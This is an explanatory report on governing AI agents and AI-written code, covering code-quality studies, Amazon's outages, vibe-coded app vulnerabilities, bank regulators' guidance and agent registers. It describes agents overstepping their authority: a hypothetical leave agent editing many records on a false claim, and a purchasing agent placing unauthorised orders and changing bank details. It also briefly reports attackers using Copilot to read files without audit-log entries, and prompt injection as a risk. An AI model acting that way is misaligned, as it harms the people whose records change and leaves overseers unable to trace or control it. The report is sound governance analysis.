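*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) makes the best case for AI-written code. It compared 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents with 4,027 by people and followed the merged ones for 90 days. In the code that Kraishan could scan, 2.9% of the agents' pull requests contained a pattern that suggests a security weakness, compared with 4.6% of people's. For example, the agents were less likely to leave passwords in the code. Projects reverted 11.5% of people's changes, 6.1% of those by OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those by Devin, another commercial agent. Claude Code had the highest rate of suspicious patterns, 9.5%, but its changes were about eight times as long as the others'.

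The choice of agent evidently matters more than whether an agent or a person wrote the code. However, caution is warranted because developers may have given agents easier tasks, the data end in July 2025, and a search for patterns would have missed the fault in the invoice page.

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, ran checking tools on code before and after each of 302,600 AI-written changes. Depending on the AI tool, between 7.5% and 14.8% of the changes introduced at least one problem. Most of the problems (89.3%) were minor "code smells", signs of untidy code that runs but will be harder to maintain. Nearly a quarter of all the problems (22.7%) were still in the latest version of the project. Liu and colleagues examined only AI-written changes, so their figures can't show whether people would have introduced fewer problems. They also cite an earlier study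 of 807 projects that adopted the coding tool Cursor. The projects sped up only temporarily, but their code stayed more complex.

How a project uses its agents seems to affect this. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) sorted projects by how far they had developed the written instructions for AI tools that they stored with their code. In the least developed projects, complexity and warnings from code-checking tools kept rising after agents arrived, while in the others they rose at first and then moderated. But the projects with the most elaborate set-ups accumulated 31.4% more duplicated code, perhaps because they used agents most heavily. Better-run projects may be more likely to write instructions, so the instructions may not be the only reason complexity and warnings moderated.

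Laboratory results look much worse. *Broken by Default* (2026) gave seven models 500 prompts each and found vulnerable code in 55.8% of the answers on average. These were older models such as GPT-4o, and no agent or programmer had tested the code before the researchers judged it. Nolan also reports figures from two vendors that gain if customers worry. CodeRabbit, which sells code review, reported 1.7 times as many issues in AI-authored code, and Apiiro, which sells security, reported roughly ten times as many security issues among developers who use AI.

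None of this gives a company good reason to treat an AI-written change as more dangerous than a colleague's change of the same size. The total number of faults is the larger concern. If a company ships three times as many changes at the same fault rate, it ships three times as many faults, and its reviewers have less time to find each one.

### AI as the reviewer

If people can't keep up, one answer is to have AI review the code too. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents now supersede human review. An agent can read every change within minutes, while a colleague may take days to get to it. Volunteer projects often stall because their maintainers have no time for review. One of the main benefits of human review is that it spreads knowledge among colleagues, and the paper predicts that agents will do this better too, by explaining each change on demand.

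Developers who receive AI reviews are less enthusiastic. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) cites a study of 31,073 comments by CodeRabbit's automated reviewer and developers' responses to them. The developers rejected 56.3% of the comments, some because they were wrong and others because they were redundant, irrelevant or at odds with how the project worked. The tool can still be worth having, but sorting through its comments takes up some of the time it was meant to save.

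A second AI check can remove much of this noise. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) used AI auditors to examine 200 publicly deployed applications. The auditors reported 2,125 distinct possible vulnerabilities. Another agent then traced each one through the code and tried to trigger it harmlessly in the live application, which left 1,287. Two researchers reviewed all of these and kept 1,186, or 92%. AI reviewers can therefore find many real faults with few false alarms if they have to prove each fault before reporting it. The method used 2.85 billion tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), or about 14 million per application, and it does not show how many faults the auditors missed.

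An AI reviewer might well have caught the fault in the invoice page, especially if it ran on a different model from the one that wrote the page.

### Amazon's outages and Microsoft's rollout

Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in one week in March 2026. Journalists blamed AI-assisted coding, Amazon denied it, and people on both sides still cite the episode. NDTV, relaying Business Insider's account of internal documents, describes two of the incidents. On 2 March, shoppers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, and Amazon lost about 120,000 orders as a result. According to the documents, Amazon's AI assistant, Q, was partly to blame. On 5 March, Amazon lost 6.3 million orders in a second failure, after somebody changed the live system without following the formal documentation and approval process.

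The Financial Times then obtained a briefing note for an engineering meeting on 10 March. The note described a "trend of incidents" with "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, and said that safeguards for new uses of generative AI were not yet fully established (Ars Technica, *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes*, 2026). *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites the newspaper's report that a new rule would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer to sign off their AI-assisted changes. According to the Financial Times, which viewed both versions of the note, someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting (Roytburg, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, 2026).

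Amazon disputes most of this. Its statement says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that none involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than they should have. The company also denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI, and says that the Financial Times corrected some of its first report. (Amazon likewise disputes reports about a separate outage in December, at its cloud business AWS, which involved its Kiro coding agent.)

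Parts of the two accounts are compatible. An engineer who acts on an AI tool's bad advice has made an AI-assisted change, even if the engineer typed every line. Business Insider also reported a 90-day "code safety reset", under which two people must review each change to about 335 critical systems. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes these as systems that directly affect customers, including ordering and payments. As reported, the two-person rule covers all changes to those systems, not only those involving AI. The newspaper and the company contradict each other on senior sign-off. The deleted line is evidence that somebody at Amazon thought AI had contributed, but it is not evidence that AI did contribute.

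The outages are therefore poor evidence that AI-written code breaks websites. They better support the view that existing controls are enough if people apply them, because the most costly failure followed a change that bypassed an approval process Amazon already had.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes how the company introduced GitHub Copilot, its AI coding assistant, to its own engineers. Microsoft first assessed what Copilot could do, where it fell short and which kinds of development it suited. A few teams then tried it, and after they found no significant risks, Microsoft extended it to more teams and broader projects. The company limited which AI models engineers could use for sensitive code. AI-written code goes through the same pull-request reviews, automated tests and security scans as other code, including scans with CodeQL, which searches for known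 types of vulnerability.

The report praises a product that Microsoft sells and gives few details about the rollout. It mentions an early finding that developers completed certain tasks 55% faster, but gives no defect rates, review times or number of teams in the pilot. Microsoft also describes human oversight as review of the AI's suggestions, targeted review of high-risk changes, "or automated checks with human escalation". Under the last option, some changes may reach the product without a person having read them. A phased rollout tests whether the tool is safe for a team to use, but not whether the company's reviewers can cope once every team is using it.

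### Software built by staff who do not program

Suppose a sales manager at the wholesaler wants the invoice page and can't wait for the programmers. The manager describes it to a service such as Lovable or Replit, uploads a spreadsheet of customers and invoices, and by lunchtime has a working page with the same fault as before.

This time nobody reviews the code, because there is no pull request. The manager tests the page by successfully downloading a few invoices. If the service runs a security scan, the manager can't tell which warnings matter. The publish button releases the page to everyone at once instead of in stages. The manager could ask the AI whether the page is secure, and the AI might even fix the fault, but the manager couldn't check its answer. All four safeguards depend on somebody involved being able to read the code.

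Programmers call this way of working "vibe coding", and it is common. Lovable reported more than eight million users and over 100,000 new applications a day by early 2026, according to Deng and colleagues, whose audit is the best evidence on how secure the results are. They collected 9,041 open-source applications in which AI had made the first commit (a saved set of changes) and at least 90% of the later work, then randomly selected 200 that were web applications open to the public. Of the 200, 91% had at least one vulnerability, and they rated almost two-thirds of the vulnerabilities critical or high-severity. Broken access control, the fault in the invoice page, was among the most common types. One application, for a healthcare provider, exposed a large volume of customer information.

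Experienced programmers may have built some of these applications, and most may not have been made for an employer. Web applications written by people often have vulnerabilities too, and the audit included none for comparison. Still, a vulnerability rate of 91% among systems already open to the public is alarming whatever a comparison would show.

RedAccess, an Israeli security firm, searched the web for material built with Lovable, Replit, Base44 and Netlify. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that it found 380,000 publicly accessible items, of which about 5,000 contained sensitive corporate data. PPC Land, summarising an article in WIRED, reports that more than 5,000 applications had essentially no login or other security, and that close to 2,000 of those appeared to expose private data, whether corporate or personal. The two accounts differ, so at least one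 is inexact. RedAccess sells security, and it searched only for items that were already public, so neither figure shows how likely a staff-built application is to leak. Even the lower figure means many leaks that the employers concerned may not have known about.

Staff were building their own tools long before these services existed, including the spreadsheets that worried the bank regulators. But a spreadsheet usually stays on a company drive, behind the company's login. An application built with one of these services can be at a public web address within minutes. It can also hold its own copy of the company's data and, if it is an agent, send emails or change records.

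A department outside engineering can build agents responsibly. Microsoft's marketing organisation used Copilot Studio, the company's agent-building tool, to make an agent that answers customers' questions about products and prices. It released the agent in stages, ran automated checks on its answers and stopped deployment when the answers fell short, while engineers watched for errors. Few sales managers who need a page within hours have engineers to call on.

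More careful prompts help somewhat. Deng and colleagues found that asking for production-ready software, and using an agent with extra security checks built in, reduced vulnerabilities more than the other measures they tried, though neither removed them all. Someone who can't read code is also unlikely to know what to ask for. Companies will probably do better with protections that the builder doesn't have to understand, such as an approved service that puts every new application behind the staff login. That would have kept strangers away from the manager's invoice page, but it would also have kept out customers, and someone who can read the code would need to review the first request to let them back in.

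## Why approval before release no longer settles the risk

A review of the sales manager's page would assess the page as it stood that day. Reviewers of older systems could rely on such an assessment for months, because those systems changed little unless the organisation changed them. An agent can become a substantially different system while its approval is still on file, even if nobody writes any code.

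### An agent that outgrew its approval

The wholesaler's personnel department wants an agent to answer employees' questions about leave, expenses and sick pay. The department fills in the intake form in January. The agent will read only the staff handbook and can't change any records. The reviewers put it in the lowest risk tier, test it with 200 questions, correct a few bad answers and approve it.

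In March, an administrator gives the agent a tool that reads and edits the leave system, so that employees can book time off by asking for it. This takes a few clicks on a settings page. In May, the supplier of the language model retires it, and the agent switches to a newer one. In July, the administrator turns on memory so that employees don't have to repeat themselves. The wholesaler requires a new review after any large change, but nobody thinks of these changes as large.

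| | Approved in January | Running in August |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Search the handbook | Search the handbook, read and edit leave records |
| Language model | The one the reviewers tested | Its successor |
| Memory | None | Stores what employees tell it |
| A likely mistake | A wrong answer | Wrong entries in many people's records |

In August, a warehouse worker mistakenly tells the agent that warehouse staff may carry ten unused days of leave into the next year. The agent stores the claim and, over the following weeks, adds ten days to the record of every warehouse worker who asks about leave. The January model usually asked for confirmation when an employee contradicted the handbook, but the new one tends to proceed without it.

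All three changes contributed. Without memory, the claim would have stayed in one conversation. Without the new tool, the other workers would have received bad advice but no extra leave. The old model would probably have asked somebody. Each change could be present or absent, so there are eight possible versions of this agent, and the reviewers tested one. Testing each change separately on the January version would have covered three more, but not the version running in August, which combined all three changes.

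### How the five assumptions fail

Approval before release assumed that the organisation knew a system existed, that its purpose was fixed, and that one team owned it. It also assumed that the system changed only at known times, and that its output led to action only through a person or a fixed program.

The wholesaler knew about its agent, although its records described the January version. For other agents, nobody ever fills in an intake form. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) cites earlier research on the unseen spread of agents, which lists "shadow agents" that nobody reported, permissions that grow bit by bit, and chains of delegation that nobody monitors. Staff-built software is even easier to miss, since someone like the sales manager can publish an application without dealing with anyone who would ask for a form. A ban on unapproved tools does not solve this.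 *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion piece in American Banker, argues that such a ban is an instruction, and that governance means having auditable evidence that people follow it. It asks whether a bank could list every AI tool its staff use, including browser extensions and personal accounts on work devices.

A fixed purpose gives reviewers something to test against. The wholesaler's form listed the agent's purpose as answering questions about staff policy. That was still true in August, but it left out the most important thing the agent did. Users can also widen an agent's purpose just by asking for something new, and no sample of 200 questions will cover everything they might ask. The purpose of staff-built software tends to grow as colleagues adopt it. A page that one salesperson made to track product samples can become the stock record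 for three departments without anyone deciding that it should.

By August, it was unclear who owned the wholesaler's agent. The personnel department ran it, the IT department ran the leave system, and an outside supplier had replaced the model. Each could explain its own part, but nobody could explain the extra leave. The problem grows when agents pass work to each other, because one agent's output becomes the next one's input and, according to the American Banker piece, a bad decision can travel through the whole process. Staff-built software, by contrast, usually has one obvious owner, but if that person leaves, there may be nobody who understands what the software does.

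The assumption that changes happen at known moments fails in several ways. The administrator's new tool was at least a deliberate change that the wholesaler could have logged. The supplier decided to replace the model, and any notice may have gone to whoever pays the supplier's bills. Changes through memory are even harder to track, because any conversation can shift the agent's behaviour. Staff-built software changes whenever its builder types another request, and the AI may rewrite parts that used to work.

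In January, the agent's answer led to action only after an employee had read it and decided what to do. The March tool removed that safeguard, though the administrator only meant to save people some typing. Staff-built software often has a fixed program between the model and the action, but nobody has checked that program, and in the sales manager's invoice page the program was at fault.

Telukunta and colleagues write, "Certifying the artifact no longer certifies the behavior." They argue that engineers designing conventional automation can list what a program will do, so approving the program amounts to approving its behaviour. An agent's behaviour also depends on its memory, on other agents and on inputs that no set of tests can fully cover. They classified documented failures of agents in production and found that 82% involved more than one of four levels: the single agent, groups of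 agents, the people supervising them, and the automated operation of the whole fleet. The exact percentage means little, because they devised the levels themselves and failures that become public are not a random sample. But the broader finding that failures often involve more than one level fits the wholesaler's case, where testing the agent alone would not have revealed that nobody was watching the leave records.

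### What US bank regulators did

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, SR 26-2. They kept much of the old approach, including effective challenge and, in most cases, validation before first use.

However, the regulators narrowed the definition of a model to cover only "complex" quantitative methods. It now excludes simple arithmetic of the kind found in spreadsheets, and software that follows fixed rules and has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. Much staff-built software, which particularly worried the regulators in 2011, would therefore fall outside the new guidance whether or not AI helped to write it.

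Footnote 3 of the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". Under the same footnote, banks should use their own risk management and governance practices to guide the controls for any tool the guidance does not cover. Conventional machine-learning models stay in scope, so the guidance can cover only part of a single process. If an agent collects a loan applicant's documents, runs the credit model and sends out the decision, the guidance applies to the credit model but not to the agent.

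Agents are still subject to supervision even though they fall outside the scope of SR 26-2. That guidance is not binding, and the regulators promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it. But they reserve the right to act on violations of law and on unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* likewise argues that banks still have to deal with the risks of agents.

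There is a reasonable case for excluding agents from the banking agencies' guidance. The earlier American Banker piece accepts that banks were holding back sensible uses of language models because they could not tell how rules written for statistical models applied to them. It criticises the regulators for removing a framework that did not fit without replacing it. It predicts that examiners will still ask how each bank tests, monitors and challenges its agents, so banks now have to guess what a good answer looks like. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that a group of attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite approach to the banking agencies, which spent the year placing agents outside their guidance.

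The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, said the agencies would issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including agents. Such a request invites banks and the public to comment before regulators decide on new guidance. As of early December 2026, more than seven months later, the agencies do not appear to have issued it.

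By June, supervisors had begun to raise AI in routine bank examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said that three leading US regulators were asking in October, among other questions, whether banks can control increasingly autonomous systems.

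The OCC then went further than the other two agencies. Its bulletin of 4 November, *Super Intelligence* (2026), introduced a framework to help its examiners evaluate how banks use AI. (The title is the OCC's new term for AI, adopted after an executive order.) The framework applies mainly to generative AI and agents, which SR 26-2 leaves out (OCC, 2026). Under it, examiners should look at how AI adds to risks that banks already manage, such as credit losses, compliance failures and operational errors, rather than treat it as a separate category of risk.

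The OCC also suggests rating a system less by its technical sophistication than by the consequences of failure, how much decision-making the bank has handed over, and how closely people oversee it. In its example, a simple rule-following agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. This November approach is a better guide than the April definition, which depends on the technique a system uses. Under the November approach, the wholesaler's agent would have moved up a tier in March, when it gained the power to edit records, even though its technology hadn't changed.

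Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists what a bank may record before it deploys an agent and again after any material change. The items include what the agent is and isn't for, who can use it, which systems and data it can reach, what actions it could take, and when a person should review or suspend it. An accurate entry on the agent's possible actions would have exposed the March change. But the framework isn't binding. The firm stresses that it creates no new expectations for banks, and the OCC phrases most of its suggestions with "may" or "could". The framework also leaves open what counts as a material change.

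### Microsoft's rebuilt standard

Microsoft has kept and expanded its pre-release review, while acknowledging that review alone is not enough. Over the past year, it rebuilt its Responsible AI Standard, the internal rules its AI products must meet. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams worked on the new version.

Microsoft's standard now separates core requirements, which always apply to a given type of technology, from scenario requirements for particular cases, such as agents or the most capable models. This lets Microsoft update its rules for agents without rewriting the rest. Microsoft also added a chapter on deploying AI applications built by other companies. Many organisations need these rules more than rules for developers, because they buy most of the AI they use.

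From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft carried out nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features, about 30% of which concerned agents. It also handled more than 450 Sensitive Use reviews, over 30% of which involved agents or autonomy. These reviews look more closely at systems that could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Microsoft has processed just over 1,900 Sensitive Use cases since 2019, and the latest year's total was roughly twice the average of the years before. The figures do not show how many products the reviewers stopped or changed.

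Microsoft sorts this volume partly by automatic routing. An employee answers a few factual questions about a product, and the answers determine its risk level and requirements. The employee doesn't need to be an expert in AI risk, and a low-risk launch skips the checks meant for a dangerous one. Microsoft added quality checks to catch products that are routed wrongly. But the routing depends on what is true when the employee answers. The wholesaler's personnel department could have answered every question truthfully in January, received the shortest list of requirements, and had no reason to look at the form again in March.

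Repeating the review after every change would take a lot of staff time. An organisation with 200 agents that each change once a month would need 200 × 12 = 2,400 reviews a year. That is almost as many as Microsoft's total for generative AI, and few organisations have as many reviewers as Microsoft.

Microsoft acknowledges that "static assessments" and tests of individual models are less effective for interactions between systems and the behaviour that emerges from them. It attributes much of an agent's risk to its set-up, permissions, memory and chains of actions, most of which can change after release. Microsoft describes its own efforts as part of a broader shift from one-time assessment towards continuous governance.

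Nobody caught a fault in Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, before its release. Outside researchers later discovered that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving an entry in the audit log that customers rely on. Microsoft could investigate only because a separate logging system had captured the activity while Copilot was running. The company searched more than 90 million security logs for signs of an attack, found no evidence that customers had been harmed, and repaired the audit log.

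### Three positions on what should change

Many people in banking think that existing governance is enough if organisations apply it. A mistaken payment is an operational loss whether a clerk or an agent makes it, and banks already have staff, limits and reporting lines for operational losses. The OCC's decision not to make AI a separate risk category follows this reasoning. The Consumer Bankers Association told the US government that the 2011 guidance remained "an effective foundation" for managing model risk, even as banks adopted AI (CBA, 2025). Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners have tools to make sure AI systems operate safely. Supporters of this view could also cite the wholesaler's case. A tool that edits personnel records is clearly a large change, so the wholesaler broke its own rule, and it might have broken a second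 set of rules too.

This argument works well for the March tool but less well for the other two changes, because the supplier chose when to retire the old model and the agent's memory has no release date. Existing governance also depends on people recognising that a change is important even when it looks like a minor setting. In addition, six months after the bankers' association praised the regulators' guidance in October 2025, the regulators withdrew it and left agents out of the replacement.

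Others want to move the main control to run time, when the agent acts. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) argues that organisations must be able to see what their systems are doing, test them and intervene, "not just assess them before deployment". The great advantage of a run-time rule is that it can block a bad action no matter how the agent arrived at it. If the leave system had refused to add more than five days to anyone's record without a manager's agreement, it would have blocked the August entries, even if the rule's author knew nothing about the memory or the new model.

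Telukunta and colleagues support this view with the law of requisite variety, which the cyberneticist Ross Ashby formulated in the 1950s. Under this law, a regulator can keep a system within bounds only if its range of responses matches the range of disturbances it faces. A single audit allows few responses (approve, reject or ask for changes), while an agent can get into thousands of situations. They cite work concluding that a one-time audit therefore cannot be the only oversight of a fleet of agents.

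But somebody has to think of the rule in advance. A five-day limit would have let through any false claim for four days, and it would not stop an agent from giving one employee another's medical details. Run-time rules also can't protect a system that nobody has connected to them, so they don't cover most of the staff-built software an organisation doesn't know about. Microsoft also has a commercial interest here, since it sells products that identify agents, enforce rules on them and monitor what they do.

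The most restrictive position is that organisations should not give highly autonomous agents certain tasks at all. The best argument for it is that testing is bad at ruling out rare, severe mistakes. If an agent has a fixed, independent chance *p* of making a disastrous error on each run, the chance of seeing no such error in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For small values of *p*, this falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in 10,000, a tester therefore needs about 30,000 runs without a disastrous error. The test runs must also resemble real work, and the tester must start again whenever the agent gets a new model or tool. Where one error could ruin a person's life or bring down a payment system, hardly any organisation could produce that evidence before the agent changed.

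Some organisations already rule out particular tasks. Dayos, the automation company in the IMDA's guide, does not let its agent handle security changes. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars, refuses requests to evaluate individual employees or to profile people by protected characteristics such as race. The OCC suggests only that uses with more serious consequences may warrant "greater restrictions on autonomy".

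People also make disastrous errors, and nobody tests a new payroll clerk 30,000 times, so a fair comparison would set the agent's error rate against that of the people it replaces. Speed also matters in some tasks. A bank under attack by someone else's agents may lose more by waiting for a person to approve each defensive step than by letting its own agent act. But an agent can repeat one mistake across thousands of records before anyone notices, which is much less likely with a clerk. Reserving irreversible steps for a person is also less of a burden than it sounds, because an agent can often prepare the whole job and leave only the last step to that person.

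Much of this disagreement goes away once people specify which agent they mean. In January, the wholesaler's agent could only read the handbook, so ordinary review was enough. From March, it could change records, so it needed limits on those changes that would hold whatever happened to its model or memory. If the department later wanted it to dismiss employees or stop their pay, the wholesaler would have good reason to refuse, however well the agent had done in tests.

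### What review before release still does well

Review before release is the best time to find a fault, because nobody has been harmed yet and the design is still easy to change. When Microsoft tested its image generator MAI-Image-1, reviewers noticed that it might add children to a picture when the request only implied them, as in "people jumping on a trampoline". Microsoft made the safety filter more sensitive before release, accepting that it would also block some harmless pictures. Monitoring after release could have found the same problem, but only after users had generated the pictures.

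Reviewers can also limit the actions available to an agent, which does not require predicting what the model will do. Microsoft's Sensitive Use review of Copilot Cowork identified prompt injection, harmful content and inaccurate results as the main risks. The agent works within its user's existing permissions and must get the user's explicit approval before it sends or modifies anything, unless the original instructions gave permission. These limits remain useful even if the tests missed some way of misleading the model. Microsoft first offered Cowork to a limited group in March 2026 and made it generally available in June. It reports that its tests showed "a higher degree of resistance" to the main risks but gives no scores.

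A review is also the natural time to decide against an agent, because once people rely on it daily, a manager who wants to withdraw it has to argue with the people who use it. The test results also provide a baseline for later checks. The wholesaler had tried 200 questions in January, so it could have repeated them in May and seen that the new model no longer stopped to ask when an employee contradicted the handbook.

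The January reviewers knew that the agent was low-risk only because it could not change any records, so they could also have asked the IT department to lock its list of tools. The administrator would then have had to come back to them in March.

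## Registering agents and giving each an owner and an identity

The wholesaler could have locked the leave agent's tools because the personnel department had filled in a form and the IT department knew the agent existed. A company can't do this for an agent it doesn't know about. Oswal and Cadeddu observe that a company can authenticate an agent that presents itself and record one that acts through the company's controls, but will miss an agent that does neither. They expect the ungoverned agents to be the ones that never present themselves. The usual remedy is an agent register, a list of the agents in use with each one's owner, purpose, tools and permissions.

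### How agents go unrecorded

Some agents arrive inside software the company already has. Suppose the supplier of the wholesaler's customer database adds an agent that can email customers, and a sales administrator switches it on. The wholesaler reviewed the database when buying it years earlier, and the agent doesn't require a new purchase, so nobody fills in a form.

Employees build other agents themselves, and slow approval gives them a reason not to report them. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) summarises interviews that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, held with executives. Some of their organisations still used review processes designed for six-month projects. When a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval, some teams stop asking. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by the US standards agency NIST, warns that a central list of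 agents is also hard to keep when staff run agents on their own computers under their own accounts.

Other agents start the rest, as Blahunka's manager session did overnight, and no person has to register them.

### How many there are

There does not appear to be a reliable count of unregistered agents across organisations. The AWS interviews covered 154 executives at 128 organisations in 23 industries. One executive said that technology chiefs who had spent years dealing with "shadow IT", software that staff adopt without telling the IT department, now face shadow AI at ten times the scale. This is one person's impression, and AWS, which published it, sells AI services.

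AWS also paid for a survey of European businesses by Strand Partners. Markovic reports that more than half of the businesses used AI, but only 24% had a documented approach to using it responsibly. The survey counted businesses that use any kind of AI and did not measure how many agents each one has. The technology chief of Boston University estimated that 40% to 50% of people there use AI at least weekly, with "some of it going rogue", but this is also a guess about AI in general, not agents.

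Asking executives is a poor way to count agents they don't know about. A company can make a better estimate of its own total by comparing two sets of records. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, tagging some and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose the wholesaler finds 50 agents in its login records and 40 in its spending records, and 25 of them appear in both. It has found 50 + 40 − 25 = 65 different agents. The login records contain 25 of the 40 agents in the spending records, or 62.5%. If they contain the same share of all agents, the total is 50 ÷ 0.625 = 80, and about 15 agents appear in neither set.

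The estimate assumes that appearing in one set of records makes an agent no more or less likely to appear in the other. But an agent that an employee runs on a free personal account will probably appear in neither, so the true total is likely to be higher.

### From discovery to retirement

The search for agents starts with records the company already keeps. Network records show which computers are sending text to language model suppliers. Login records show which outside programs employees have allowed into their mailboxes and files, while card statements and cloud bills show who is paying for agent services. None of these would reliably reveal the agent in the customer database, which runs on the supplier's computers under an existing subscription, so somebody also has to look through the settings of purchased software.

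Oswal and Cadeddu think disagreements between the sources are the most useful result. An agent that appears in a program's code but has never run is not a governance problem, but a running program that holds a company credential and appears in nobody's code is a large one. Their company has built software for this kind of scan but, as of August 2026, had not added it to its running system.

They also learn about agents from refused actions. Their control system blocks any action that nobody has defined, and an administrator can see from each refusal what some agent was trying to do. The system keeps one line in its log for each type of action, because an agent may retry a blocked action so often that recording every attempt would fill the log.

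The company then writes an entry for each agent it wants to keep. ABT Labs, which publishes guidance on agent identity, would include an accountable executive, a risk tier and a status as well as the owner and the permitted systems and actions. If the wholesaler had registered its leave agent in September, after correcting the extra leave, the entry might have looked like this:

| Field | Entry |
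|---|---|
| Identifier | leave-agent |
| Purpose | Answer questions about staff policy; book leave when an employee asks |
| Owner | Joan Whitfield, personnel manager |
| Accountable executive | Operations director |
| Tools | Search the handbook; read leave records; edit leave records |
| Data | Staff handbook, leave balances, stored conversations |
| Permissions | Edit only the record of the employee who is asking; no access to pay or medical files |
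| Model and memory | Supplier's May version; memory on since July |
| Risk tier | Medium |
| Status | Active |
| Next review | 1 December, or at any change to tools, model or memory |

Most of this resembles a bank's inventory entry for a credit model. The main additions are the tools, data and permissions.

Under ABT Labs' rule, an agent without an entry in the register gets no credentials. This gives people a practical reason to register their agents, since an agent can't open the leave system without a login. But an employee can still get around the rule by letting an agent use their own login.

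After registering an agent, the company gives it an identity, which is a unique name in the login system and a way to prove that the name is its own. The quickest method is to save a secret key where the agent can read it. NIST warns that such a key does not prove who is using it, because anyone who copies it can present it, and that keys are often stored unprotected in configuration files and logs. In the system Oswal and Cadeddu describe, the platform that runs the agent checks facts the agent cannot choose, such as what program it is and where it is running, and then issues a credential that expires within minutes. NIST recommends SPIFFE, an open framework, for identifying software within a company. Microsoft sells Entra Agent ID, a service that gives agents verifiable identities.

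At each periodic review, the owner confirms that people still need the agent and that its entry is accurate. Software can check part of the entry every night by comparing the registered tools and model with the current settings. This check would have flagged the leave agent's new tool in March. If the owner has left the company, somebody else has to take over or the agent should stop running.

Retiring an agent means withdrawing its credentials in every system that accepts them. Deleting the agent from a menu isn't enough, because anyone who finds a forgotten key can still use it to enter the leave system. The company should keep the register entry and mark it as retired, since an investigator may need it a year later to interpret an old log. Short-lived credentials make a missed step less dangerous, because an agent whose last credential was valid for ten minutes loses access within ten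 minutes unless someone renews it.

### Agents that live for minutes

A register that people update by hand can't keep up with agents that exist for a single task. Even if they update it diligently, most of the agents listed will already have finished. Oswal and Cadeddu predict that if a person must register each agent before it acts, people will either skip the step or run their agents outside the controls to avoid the delay.

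The best reply is to register types of agent instead of individual agents. Blahunka's 34 sessions were of only three types (manager, builder and reviewer), so three entries would have covered the whole night. Each session would still need its own short-lived credential, carrying the name of its type and a run number that the system generates. Oswal and Cadeddu do something similar on their own platform, where each customer has its own copies of a few standard agents. The platform works out each copy's identifier from the customer and the type instead of storing a separate record.

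Registering agents by type works only if agents of the same type are alike in the ways that matter. Two copies of the leave agent with different memories may treat the same request differently. A manager agent can also write new instructions for each agent it starts, and may give one of them a job that no entry describes. The company can reduce the problem by barring every agent of a type from tools or data not listed in that type's entry, whatever the agent's instructions. The log then has to record what varies between runs, including the model version, the instructions and any stored memory the agent read.

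Registering types therefore answers the objection for agents a company starts through its own platform. It helps much less with agents on an employee's laptop, where there may be no platform to assign the run number.

### Whose login the agent uses

Suppose a warehouse worker, T. Reyes, asks the leave agent about unused leave in August, and the agent adds ten days to Reyes's record. The leave system's log will differ depending on how the agent logged in.

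| How the agent logs in | What the log records | Whom an investigator can trace |
|---|---|---|
| With Joan Whitfield's login | "J. Whitfield changed record 4417" | Whitfield, who may have had nothing to do with it |
| Through a service account shared by four programs | "hr-service changed record 4417" | Nobody, without evidence from elsewhere |
| Under its own identity, with authority from Reyes | "leave-agent, run 0932, acting for T. Reyes, changed record 4417" | The agent and the run, Reyes, and Whitfield through the register |

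Lending an agent a personal login, which NIST describes as common, also makes the log unreliable as a record of the employee's own actions. Once an agent has made changes under Whitfield's login, Whitfield can plausibly deny any change recorded under it, including those Whitfield made. NIST regards this as a particular problem in financial transactions and the sharing of health information, where organisations need proof of who did what.

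A service account belongs to software, so no employee is blamed for changes made through it. Problems arise when several programs share one account, or when a new agent inherits an account with permissions meant for something else. In *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, Bradshaw (2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent set up using common shortcuts. A team connects it to an existing account to meet a deadline, and it has no named sponsor. Two weeks later, auditors find that it has placed orders beyond its authority, renewed contracts at outdated prices and changed suppliers' bank details. The evidence is scattered across chat records, fragments of prompts and tool logs.

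Delegation takes more work to set up. Most systems for it use OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program limited access without handing over a password. In the leave agent's case, it would work roughly like this:

1. Reyes signs in and asks the agent about leave.
2. The agent proves its own identity to the company's login server.
3. The server checks that Reyes may use this agent and issues a token, a short-lived digital pass that identifies both of them and is valid only for the leave system.
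4. The agent presents the token with its request, and the leave system logs both names.

If the agent works unattended overnight, Reyes isn't there to sign in, so the agent's authority has to come from its owner or another named person. Permissions and run-time rules should define what that authority allows.

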